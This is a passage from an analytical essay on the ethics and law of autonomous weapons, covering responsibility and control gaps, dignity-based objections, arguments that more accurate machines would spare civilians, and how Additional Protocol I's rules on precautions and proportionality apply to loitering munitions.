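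These conditions are sensible, but an average could hide the unfairness that Simpson and Müller want to avoid. A munition might be safer than pilots for townspeople but more dangerous for refugees living in tents. The comparison should therefore hold for each group that the weapon endangers. It should also cover the whole war, because an air force that can attack without risking its pilots may attack more often. If each mission were half as dangerous to civilians but the air force flew three times as many missions, civilians would be worse off.

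Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault even if everyone does their duty. This leaves a gap in blame, but the authority that set the tolerance level and the commander who relied on it can still explain and defend their decisions. If the relatives of the dead are owed an explanation from someone who had the power to decide otherwise, they can get one. They may not get someone to blame, even if they are owed that too, but the same is true of many deaths from ordinary artillery.

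### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps can't exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but there is no human to blame. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to blame someone, but people can't have a reason to do something impossible, so the definition contradicts itself. On their view, in a supposed gap, either the harm was an accident and no blame is fitting, or somebody is indirectly to blame, such as an engineer who neglected a safety measure.

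They also think it is a mistake to ask what a human would deserve for the same act. Sparrow's example is persuasive largely because we think a human pilot would stand trial. A machine without moral understanding is more like a small child, and when a small child does harm, sometimes nobody is to blame.

The charge of contradiction doesn't defeat Sparrow's argument, because he doesn't have to claim that blame is appropriate after the surrendering soldiers have died. His argument starts from the premise that people shouldn't fight with weapons that leave nobody responsible, which could be true even if each death, considered alone, were a blameless accident.

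Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they argue for replacing the idea with that of a control gap, which they had already proposed in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). A control gap exists when a system's control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap, and so does a machine that endangers others more than is morally acceptable for a machine of its type. The people who design, build and regulate the machine have a duty to close the gap, for example through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

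This idea is useful in practice because people can look for a control gap before anybody dies. If a munition can't recognise people in tents, there is a control gap as soon as an air force plans to use it near a refugee camp. Engineers can fix the sensor, or the air force can keep the munition away from the camp, even if philosophers still disagree about blame. But somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable, so the idea of a control gap needs something like Simpson and Müller's tolerance level.

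*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating questions of knowledge from questions of control is useful because they have different remedies. Better records, for example, may help investigators find out who was responsible for a strike, but they won't help a commander control the next strike.

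### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal is that people could close the gap by voluntarily accepting responsibility. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard described this as a "moral gambit", in which those who design or use an unpredictable weapon hope it will do nothing terrible but agree beforehand to take responsibility if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard consider the gambit permissible only for non-lethal autonomous weapons, because they think too much is at stake with lethal ones.

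Having someone accept responsibility for a weapon's mistakes in advance has some merit. Matthias notes that operators of ordinary machines already signal that they accept responsibility when they start them. Someone who has agreed to answer for a weapon's mistakes also has a strong motive to test it. But the operator of an ordinary machine has a manual describing what the machine will do, while the user of an unpredictable weapon is closer to accepting responsibility for whatever it does. Promising to take the blame doesn't help anyone predict the weapon's behavior, so punishing the person who promised could still be unfair. Soldiers also may not be free to refuse. If a lieutenant would lose their job for declining to sign, the signature shows only that their superiors wanted someone else to be responsible.

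### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which an organisation blames a failure on a human operator who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

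After the second Patriot accident in 2003, an army board recommended reprimanding the officer whose order had set off an unintended launch. The officer could have aborted the missile and so bore some of the blame, but others had chosen the automatic mode, designed the procedure and provided the training. Reprimanding only the officer would have left the same mode, procedure and training in place for the next crew.

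In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) worries about nearly the opposite problem, that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement. Both dangers can arise in the same organisation, for example when a general points to the software's test results while the sergeant who pressed "approve" faces the inquiry.

Adding a human approver may therefore make matters worse. Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but warned that it returns when the approver relies on a computer for information about the target. If a screen wrongly labels an airliner as a fighter, the pilot who fires has made the final decision without a fair chance to get it right.

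### How much control does fair blame require?

If it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't control, an armed force that wants someone to be responsible must give that person control beforehand. The person who launches a weapon needs to know how often it fails in the conditions they expect and which mistakes it tends to make. They also need a real chance to reduce the risk by shrinking the search area, choosing another weapon or refusing to launch. Engineers and regulators need similar knowledge and influence over their own work. This requirement is close to the tracing condition, but it adds that the person must have been able to act on what they knew.

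None of this requires a person to approve every strike. The commander on the narrow mission can meet the standard without a radio link if they have studied the map and the test reports, while an analyst who approves every strike at 20 seconds per name may not. Seumas Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, argues that even unpredictable, self-learning weapons could be morally acceptable under restricted conditions. If the people who launch such a weapon are to be held responsible, one condition should be that they know what kinds of error to expect. They don't know this if a munition has rewritten its target profile since its last test, so freezing its software before the mission would do more to make blame fair than adding an approval button.

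An attack may be wrong even when it is clear whom to blame. If a commander launches the wide mission knowing of the 30% risk, there is no responsibility gap, because the commander clearly took the risk and shouldn't have.

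## Would machine killing be wrong even if it were accurate and accountable?

It might be, but the arguments are much stronger against weapons that target people than against those that target equipment, and accuracy still matters under all of them.

Suppose engineers build a drone that searches for enemy infantry. It wrongly kills a civilian or a surrendering soldier in one strike in 200, while human soldiers on the same missions do so in one attack in 100. The commander has studied the trials and will answer for the results, so there is no responsibility gap. Many objections to autonomous weapons would not apply to this drone, because they concern faults that engineers could fix. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) calls such objections "contingent". *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends emphasising the objection based on human dignity, because better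 technology is less likely to overcome it.

### A human decision for each death

The best-known version of the dignity argument comes from Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong, even if they obey the law of war and save lives on average. If it is, he told the UN Human Rights Council, no level of technical competence could justify using them, even against enemy fighters.

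Heyns objects to machine killing because somebody must decide to use lethal force and take on the moral burden of each life lost. A machine can judge whether a ball is out, but decisions with grave consequences for a person call for human judgement. Heyns notes that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence for a similar reason. Delegating the decision to kill removes human deliberation in cases where there would have been time for it.

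Heyns also worried about measuring machines against the minimum that the law requires of soldiers. Soldiers can be cruel, but they can also show mercy. The law may allow an infantryman to shoot an enemy soldier who is washing in a river, and some would hold their fire. A drone built only to obey the law would attack. A trial that counted unlawful deaths would not distinguish the drone from an infantryman who spared the man, because both acted lawfully.

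Engineers could partly make up for this. The drone has no life to protect, so its software could follow stricter rules than the law requires, such as never attacking a soldier who isn't holding a weapon. Such a rule might spare more people than soldiers' mercy does. But it would apply only to situations that somebody had anticipated, while a soldier can respond to a plea that nobody expected.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from human rights law and the law of war. He argues that the rights to life and due process allow killing only under limited conditions, and that a person must judge whether those conditions hold. He concludes that states and individuals have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless people have determined "in each and every case" that the force is morally and legally legitimate.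 The duty would also bind police, border guards and prisons. Asaro suggests that similar arguments could apply to automated decisions about detention, eviction and health care.

The comparison with due process is more convincing for police than for armies. A suspect can normally explain themselves to an officer or a court, and a machine that killed them first would take that chance away. Soldiers in battle rarely get to explain themselves to the enemy. A pilot who bombs a compound can't listen to anyone inside it, and few people think this alone makes the attack wrong.

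### Bombs, mines and hateful soldiers

Heyns and Asaro's dignity argument can be consistent with accepting bombs, even though a bomb doesn't deliberate either, because a person chooses what the bomb will hit. Nobody chooses a landmine's victim, and Heyns gives this kind of concern as one reason why states banned landmines. The argument therefore condemns some old weapons along with the new ones.

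Artillery is a harder case for the dignity objection, because an officer who shells a wood full of enemy troops doesn't know who is in it or which of them will die. If respect for dignity requires a separate decision about each victim, it rules out this attack and a large part of modern warfare. If a decision about the troops in the wood is enough, a commander who sends an autonomous drone to attack those same troops for ten minutes has made much the same decision. The objection then applies mainly when a commander's decision is too general to concern anyone in particular, such as sending the drone to search a province for a week.

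*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people already delegate life-and-death decisions to automated air defences. It suggests that insisting on human control might keep people's hands clean while allowing more harm. But these defences mostly fire at incoming missiles, so accepting them doesn't commit anyone to letting a machine select human targets.

Arguments against machine killing can also idealise human soldiers. *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015) observes that soldiers seldom think about an enemy's moral worth when they fire. At most they consider whether the target is legal, and some act out of hatred. The article grants that a soldier could have acted for better reasons and that a machine never can, but it sees little sense in judging machines by a capacity they lack. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*,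 disputes objections that rely on machines not being human, including the claim that combatants must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice to be entitled to kill. Drone pilots who work far from the battlefield would also struggle to meet that standard.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) imagines an aircraft that can fly by remote control or autonomously. When it kills someone, only the person who set the switch knows whether a machine selected the target. The essay concedes that a wrong can be invisible, since a peeping Tom who is never caught still violates someone's privacy. But the victim's death is the same in both modes, so any extra wrong must lie in what the commander did.

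### What does "dignity" mean?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity can support such a specific conclusion. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, Birnbacher (2016) describes dignity as an open concept that lets even fierce opponents "speak with one voice". That openness is useful for a declaration, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular weapon is acceptable.

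The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post by Ariadna Pop, considers two meanings of dignity. In the Kantian sense, dignity is the unconditional worth that people have because they can make their own choices. Killing a person takes away that ability whether a human or a machine does it, so this meaning gives no special reason to object to machines. In the second sense, dignity is a high rank, once reserved for nobles and now granted to everyone. Being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult to that rank, but Pop finds that opponents of the weapons don't usually argue this.

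*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (2025) points out that if dignity is inherent, no weapon can take it away. It suggests that critics probably mean that a person was treated as if they had no dignity. This reading is sensible, but it leaves open which treatment counts. Birnbacher ties dignity to basic rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation and extreme suffering. On this view, unpredictable autonomous weapons overhead could violate civilians' dignity by keeping them in constant dread, but so could drones with human pilots.

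The appeal to dignity can even favour autonomous weapons. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* asks whether a more precise weapon that kills instantly might be an improvement on one that doesn't. Anyone who objects to the infantry-hunting drone therefore has to name a more specific wrong than a violation of dignity.

### Respect between enemies

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, tries to explain why machine killing would be wrong even if it were accurate and accountable, using an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that the rules of war depend on enemies treating each other as persons, even while they fight. A soldier who checks whether a distant figure is a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. If a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have decided whether the person should live or die.

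Sparrow's objection to this version is that a machine that isn't a moral agent is better understood as a tool, so the relationship is between the victims and the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom it will kill either. If that officer can respect the enemy, so can an officer who launches an autonomous drone.

The second version of Sparrow's argument is that sending a machine to kill people can express disrespect for them. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, even though the dead person doesn't suffer. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and Sparrow argues that most people already regard killing by robot as treating the enemy like vermin. He cites a survey that found strong hostility to such killing. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the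 same Hellfire missile may kill the victim whether a robot, a remote pilot or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that the officer's weapon is the whole autonomous system, and that choosing it can be disrespectful whatever missile it carries.

Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics might like. If machine killing is wrong because of shared attitudes, it could become less wrong as people get used to the weapons. But attitudes can also harden. Sparrow compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier one against chemical weapons, which people came to see as evil in themselves only after a period of argument. The comparison explains how a ban might gain authority, but it gives someone who doesn't share the revulsion little reason to support one.

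The surveys may also overstate principled opposition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion in nine countries, measured it with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. But people could agree with all three simply because they expect such weapons to massacre civilians. According to the study, testing for principled opposition would require questions that vary the weapon's performance. If hostility fell sharply once people heard that a drone killed half as many civilians, Sparrow's explanation for it would lose much of its support.

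Respect for civilians matters too. Over 1,000 attacks, the hypothetical error rates would mean ten wrongful killings by soldiers and five by the drone. An army that chose soldiers to avoid insulting the enemy would have to justify that choice to the families of the five additional people killed.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. This objection applies less clearly to software that learns from examples, and the imagined drone already makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

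Purves and colleagues' other objection applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. They imagine a racist soldier who attacks only lawful targets but kills them out of hatred, and a sociopath who fights within the rules but can't understand why a human life is a reason to hesitate. Either might behave exactly like a good soldier, yet most people would be uneasy about sending them to war. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it has no moral reasons for what it does. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but Purves and colleagues think a policy of deploying large numbers of them would be much worse, and that adopting autonomous weapons would be such a policy.

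The sociopath is unsettling partly because we fear what he will do when nobody is watching, and the drone's test record is supposed to remove that fear. The drone also has a commander, who may have launched it to defend a town and may care a great deal about its people. In that case someone acted for the right reasons in launching the drone, though nobody did when the software selected a target. But the racist soldier's commander might have equally good reasons, and the soldier's hatred would still be troubling.

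James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that robots able to tell civilians from combatants should also be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. A drone that changed its behaviour after criticism would be less like a sociopath, though people could still disagree about whether it was acting for reasons or only responding as it had been trained to.

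Purves and colleagues conclude that there is a strong reason against these weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the machines were significantly better morally than soldiers. They concede that a landmine able to recognise civilians might be better than an ordinary one, even though it would select victims without moral reasons. They don't specify how many lives saved would outweigh their objection. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a soldier is killed by a machine or a human. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that some of the usual objections apply to established weapons too, and that the present problem with autonomous weapons is their unpredictability.

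### The case for the more accurate weapon

In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that there may be a moral imperative to use autonomous weapons if they can reduce casualties. He doesn't expect them to be perfectly ethical. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* sets the threshold that they must outperform soldiers in sparing noncombatants. Arkin expects this to be possible because robots could have better sensors, combine information faster and never become angry or frustrated. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, also argues that there are strong moral reasons to continue developing the weapons, and that any argument for a ban would have to outweigh those reasons.

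Sparrow objects to Arkin's threshold on the grounds that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants isn't excused because others kill three. This objection is right about deliberate and negligent killing, where soldiers could obey the rules. It is less convincing about mistakes that happen despite proper care, because no weapon or soldier avoids all of those, and choosing the means that causes fewer seems the least that civilians can ask.

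Some defenders add that civilians would choose the safer weapon. Brian Williams claimed that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to ground operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. Sparrow replies that people don't freely consent when both options threaten their lives. Their preference can't justify an attack that would otherwise be wrong, but it is a good reason to carry out a justified attack in the way they prefer. Most people in danger probably care more about surviving than about what selected the target. But civilians can't waive an enemy soldier's claim to respect, and that soldier may gain nothing from the drone's accuracy.

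Arkin's main evidence of soldiers' poor conduct is a 2006 US Army survey from the Iraq war. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, troops said they had committed war crimes, had seen others commit them without reporting it, and didn't know what counted as one. The survey shows that human conduct could be much better, but not that machines would do better, because they make different mistakes. A drone won't take revenge for a dead friend, but it might mistake a farmer carrying a rifle for a fighter.

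Researchers would have to compare the drone with soldiers who have the same camera footage and the same time to decide to show that it is better. Otherwise the result might only show that soldiers need better cameras. Asaro would spend research money on improving human decisions, and Arkin, writing in Communications of the ACM, also mentions software that gives soldiers ethical advice. If soldiers with such help erred in one attack in 300 and the drone erred in one in 200, that would be a reason to keep the soldiers.

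The comparison would also need a large sample. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1% by the usual statistical standards takes about 4,700 comparable engagements for the drone and as many for the soldiers. Trials could supply that many, but volunteers who pretend to surrender aren't terrified or bleeding, and real enemies will try to fool the software. Even if drones made fewer errors in each attack, more frequent wars could cancel out that advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. Arkin favours a moratorium until such questions are answered, followed by a gradual introduction.

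### How much control does each argument demand?

The table applies the arguments to the radar-hunting munition on its narrow mission and to the infantry-hunting drone. The verdicts are inferences.

| Argument | Control required | Radar-hunting munition | Infantry-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns and Asaro | A human decision about each use of lethal force | No | No |
| Sparrow | No killing by means that express disrespect | Unclear | No |
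| Purves and colleagues | A person decides, unless the machine is significantly better morally | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Ban on targeting people | No machine selection of human targets | Yes | No |
| Arkin | As much control as reduces civilian harm | Yes, if it outperforms pilots | Yes, if the evidence holds up |

Heyns and Asaro set the strictest requirement, and an approval button alone wouldn't meet it. Asaro wants a "considered and informed decision", which an officer can hardly make after 20 seconds on a name. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* is more lenient. It argues that people maintain respect to the extent that they still make the decision to kill or act on a computer's advice. That seems right only if they could realistically reject the advice.

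A ban on targeting people, which the ICRC has proposed, doesn't follow from dignity alone. A munition aimed at a radar can also kill its crew, who have as much dignity as infantry. But there are other reasons to treat the two kinds of target differently. A crew can avoid the attack by leaving the radar or switching it off, but soldiers can't change the human shape that a weapon would target. People are also harder to classify. Sparrow notes that in some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that a badly wounded soldier may look like one lying in ambush. Sparrow accepts, however, that machines hunting submarines, tanks or air defences in a confined area may reliably distinguish military from civilian objects.

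Arkin's standard could require a great deal of human control or none. A supervisor's veto should stay if it prevents more wrongful deaths than it causes, but not if it mostly delays the interception of missiles. Arkin therefore treats control as a safety measure with no value of its own. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, would resist this, fearing that violence at machine speed erodes ethical thinking in war and perhaps in public life too. National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026) insists that soldiers, not AI, should kill enemies, but its reason is that responsibility should stay with humans, as it does in the imagined case, where the commander has accepted it.

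In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Leonard Kahn (2022) defends "Restrictionism", a middle position that takes the concern about dignity seriously without banning every use. A position like this seems best supported. For weapons that attack equipment away from civilians, it is reasonable to require enough human control to keep harm low. For weapons that target people, there should be a strong presumption that a person decides on each attack, and only a large and well-tested reduction in wrongful deaths could overcome it. Halving the error rate might be enough, but an army that relied on this would first need to demonstrate it over thousands of comparable engagements.

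## How much human control does the law of war already require?

No treaty on the law of war mentions human control, but armies can't obey the rules on attacks without a good deal of it. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand what it might hit and how much harm it might do to civilians. When the weapon searches for hours, they can judge this only if somebody limits what it can target, where and for how long. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires people to make these judgements or allows a machine to make them if it does so well enough.

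The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Turkey aren't parties to it, but many of its rules also bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding. The ICRC's *Rule 12* treats the Protocol's definition of indiscriminate attacks as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. But before the GGE adopted its report in September 2026, Turkey stated for the United Nations record that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text as settled customary law.

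### Attacks that nobody can aim or limit

Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires.

The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 classifies launching an autonomous weapon without knowing what else might trigger it as an indiscriminate attack. By this standard, if two commanders send the radar-hunting munition on the same narrow mission and only one has checked the map for airports that might trigger it, the other has launched an indiscriminate attack, even if the desert turns out to be empty. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), the American lawyer Michael Schmitt quotes a similar view from the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who considers the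 attacker's "nonchalant state of mind" the key factor.

Some weapons are unlawful however carefully people use them. The ICRC puts weapons that keep learning after activation in this category if their users can't foresee what will trigger a strike. It takes much the same view of complex swarms, because engineers can predict their behaviour only as a set of probabilities. That reason seems too broad, since the munition's 5% error rate and the accuracy of an artillery shell are also probabilities. It matters more whether engineers have measured the probabilities in conditions like those of the mission.

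The law also limits how much doubt about a target is acceptable before a weapon strikes. In case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Schmitt interprets this as enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, a threshold that is higher on a battlefield than in a quiet town. Software needs a numerical threshold instead, such as how closely a signal must match the target profile. Schmitt concludes that operators must be able to set acceptable levels of doubt for the circumstances, so an air force could not simply use a factory setting meant for the desert when operating over a city.

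These rules are hardest to apply to weapons that target people. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises their hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. Even people disagree about some signals. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. An army that sent out swarms of drones that couldn't recognise surrender or injury might also violate the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors.

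### Precautions before an attack

Article 57 lists the precautions that attackers must take. The right-hand column applies them to the radar-hunting munition.

| Duty under Article 57 | What it could require |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Send a scouting drone over the area first |
| Choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm | Use a version with a radio link |
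| Don't launch an attack that would be disproportionate | Assess who is near every radar the munition might find |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Call the munition back if civilians arrive |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances don't permit | Broadcast a warning, if this won't make crews switch off their radars |
| Between similar objectives, attack the one that endangers civilians least | Make the software prefer the radar further from a road |

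A small engineering choice can create a legal problem under the last duty. If the munition finds two radars of similar military value and dives on the one with the stronger signal, it may hit the one where an attack puts civilians in more danger. Whoever planned the attack could have foreseen this and asked for a different rule for choosing between targets.

Several of the duties require only what is feasible, meaning practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt argues that an attacker may not rely on an autonomous weapon alone if a scouting drone would make identification noticeably more reliable. But the attacker doesn't have to send the drone if it would face too much danger or could save more civilians elsewhere.

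The duty to choose the least harmful weapon comes closest to requiring human control. According to Schmitt, using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one would probably achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and without significant risk to its operator. The ICRC adds that attackers can't excuse omitting a precaution by saying their chosen weapon made it impossible. An air force that has the munition both with and without a link may therefore have to use the linked version near a road. But the duty sets no fixed minimum of control, because it would favour the autonomous weapon if that were the safer of the two.

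### Six hours between launch and strike

Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect when deciding to attack. In Schmitt's example, an attacker expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen. The attack is still lawful under this rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. An artillery shell usually lands within a minute or two of the attacker forming that expectation, but a loitering munition can strike hours later.

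Suppose a commander launches the munition at 08:00 to spend six hours searching an area that a road crosses. Friendly aircraft will fly through at noon. Scouts have found three radars and no civilians near them.

| Time | What happens | What a new assessment would find |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The commander launches the munition | No civilian harm expected and a large military advantage |
| 10:00 | Fighting reaches a nearby town and people flee along the road | A growing risk near the southern radar |
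| 11:30 | Forty refugees stop beside that radar | A strike there would kill about 20 people |
| 12:30 | The air raid is over | Destroying a radar gains little |
| 13:30 | The munition dives on the southern radar | Excessive harm |

The expected harm has risen and the advantage has almost disappeared. Yet nobody made a decision at 13:30, so the legality of the attack depends mainly on what the commander could foresee at 08:00. If the commander's own army was planning to attack the town, the commander could easily have foreseen that people would flee along the road.

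The risk can be estimated roughly. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that refugees will stop beside the radar the munition eventually hits and stay there. If a strike in those circumstances kills 20 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.4 when the munition strikes after one hour and about 2.3 when it strikes after six. (All these figures are invented.)

In the ICRC's view, commanders must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period of the mission, after allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. An average across possible strikes doesn't meet this standard, even if the commander considers 2.3 expected deaths acceptable for protecting an air raid. Here one foreseeable strike kills 20 people for almost no advantage, so on this view the commander would have to shorten the mission, keep the munition away from the road or use a version with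 a link.

This test would be extremely strict if taken literally. A cruise missile that flies for an hour might also arrive after refugees have reached the target, and the ICRC gives no figure for how unlikely an event must be before a commander may ignore it. But the commander can at least watch the one place where the missile is going. The case against searching after noon is stronger, because the commander knew at launch when the raid would end, and destroying the radar after that would have had little military value to justify civilian deaths.

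### What counts as one attack?

Under the Protocol, any violent act against the enemy is an attack, even in defense. This definition doesn't settle whether a six-hour search that ends in several strikes is one attack or several, and whether the mission is lawful can depend on the answer.

Suppose the munition carries three warheads and hits all three radars. Nobody dies at two of them, and 20 civilians die at the third. Suppose also that destroying one radar could justify at most eight civilian deaths, although the law sets no such number. If the whole mission is one attack, the limit is 24 deaths and the mission is lawful. If each strike is a separate attack, the third exceeds the limit of eight and is unlawful.

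The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, but it lets commanders consider a larger advantage when several strikes serve a common objective, such as disabling an air-defence system. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that attackers should assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC still insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits, which would exclude a week-long patrol that strikes whatever it finds.

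The ICRC also argues that each of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon. Its main reason is that people must make the legal assessments, and they can't make them after activation because the weapon then works without them. This assumes that only people can make the assessments, which the other side denies. A comparison with mines is more persuasive, because a 1996 protocol to the CCW applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. Dating the attack from when the munition picks a radar would also let a commander claim at 08:00 that the duty to take precautions hadn't started yet.

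### Calling off an attack

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. If a scouting drone shows the refugees at 11:30 and the munition has a radio link, the commander must recall the munition or steer it away from the southern radar.

The commander can't do this without a link. A speaker at a Sanremo round table (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021) describes precautions as a continuous duty that can last into the attack itself. But the duty falls on those with the authority and practical ability to act, so a commander who can't recall the munition doesn't break the law at 11:30 by failing to do so. Any fault lies in having launched a munition that nobody could recall, even though a better choice was feasible.

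Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, denies that the law requires human judgement in choosing targets, but maintains that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on either outside information or its own sensor data. Jensen also accepts that nobody can recall a shell or some missiles after firing. These views are consistent only if launching a loitering munition differs from firing a shell, which it does because the munition hasn't yet selected a target at launch.

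The ICRC wants designers to let an operator monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. If that isn't possible, the weapon needs a way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. In this example, a timer set to disable the weapon at noon would have saved the refugees even if nobody had noticed them.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

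Article 36 of the Protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to review new weapons and determine whether the law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. A state reviewing the munition might find its use lawful in deserts but not in cities.

Reviews limit missions less than one might expect. Schmitt explains that reviewers consider a weapon's normal, expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. They don't usually assess proportionality, because it depends on the particular attack. A reviewer could therefore approve the munition without considering refugees on a road at noon. The ICRC, by contrast, thinks rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it wants. But each state reviews its own weapons, so one air force might allow one-hour searches and another nine-hour searches.

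States must also repeat the review if a change to the weapon affects how it works. The ICRC includes changes that machine-learning software makes to how a weapon selects or attacks targets. If the munition adjusted its target profile after every flight, lawyers would need to review it each time, which is another reason to freeze the software before each mission. Jensen acknowledges that states don't always carry out the required reviews.

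### Does the law imply a duty of human control?

The argument that existing law already implies such a duty runs roughly as follows:

1. The law places its duties on people, including "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. These duties require judgements about context, such as whether an object is a military objective and whether civilian harm would be excessive.
3. A person who launches an autonomous weapon can make these judgements only about strikes that they can foresee.
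4. They can foresee the possible strikes only if the weapon's targets, area and time are limited.
5. Therefore, using such a weapon without those limits is unlawful.

This is the ICRC's position. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC also cites the 2023 report in which the GGE accepted that control is necessary to comply with the law. But the ICRC concedes that states disagree about which limits follow from existing rules, which is one reason it wants new rules. SIPRI (2021) likewise presents several of these limits as open questions, including how long a weapon may operate before its users must suspend or end its mission.

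Other lawyers hold that the law regulates how armies attack and what harm they may cause, and contains no separate standard of control. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who argued in 2019 that control can help protect civilians but shouldn't be "an end in itself". An American working paper for the GGE in 2018 similarly focused on whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Russia combines elements of both positions. In September 2026 it opposed any new restrictions but called human control important for compliance, and wanted each state to choose the form of that control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

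Schmitt offers the most practical version of this second view. A commander could decide before launch how much civilian harm would be acceptable for a type of target, and the weapon would not strike if it detected a risk of more. If the munition had carried a camera and been programmed not to dive when it detected more than two people near a radar, the refugees would have survived. But the software could not detect that the air raid was over, so at 13:30 it might still kill two people for almost no military advantage. Schmitt recognises that such thresholds must be very conservative and that operators must be able to adjust them as the military situation changes, but nobody can do so on a six-hour mission without a link. Both readings therefore lead to nearly the same advice here, which is to fit a link or end the search at noon.

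Jensen and the ICRC would disagree about a munition that could also determine when the raid had ended and assess proportionality more accurately than a commander could. Jensen would see no legal obstacle to using it, because he wants the "best application possible" of the law, whether or not a human provides it. The ICRC would object that people can't delegate the judgement that an attack is lawful.

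The Protocol's wording gives the ICRC some support. The proportionality rule refers to harm that an attacker expects and an advantage that the attacker anticipates, so somebody must have formed an expectation. Conference records also show that the states drafting Article 57 argued about whom it should bind. Switzerland, for example, worried about placing too much responsibility on junior officers. This is good evidence that a person must make a judgement before launch, but weak evidence that a person must make another before every strike, because the drafters weren't considering that question.

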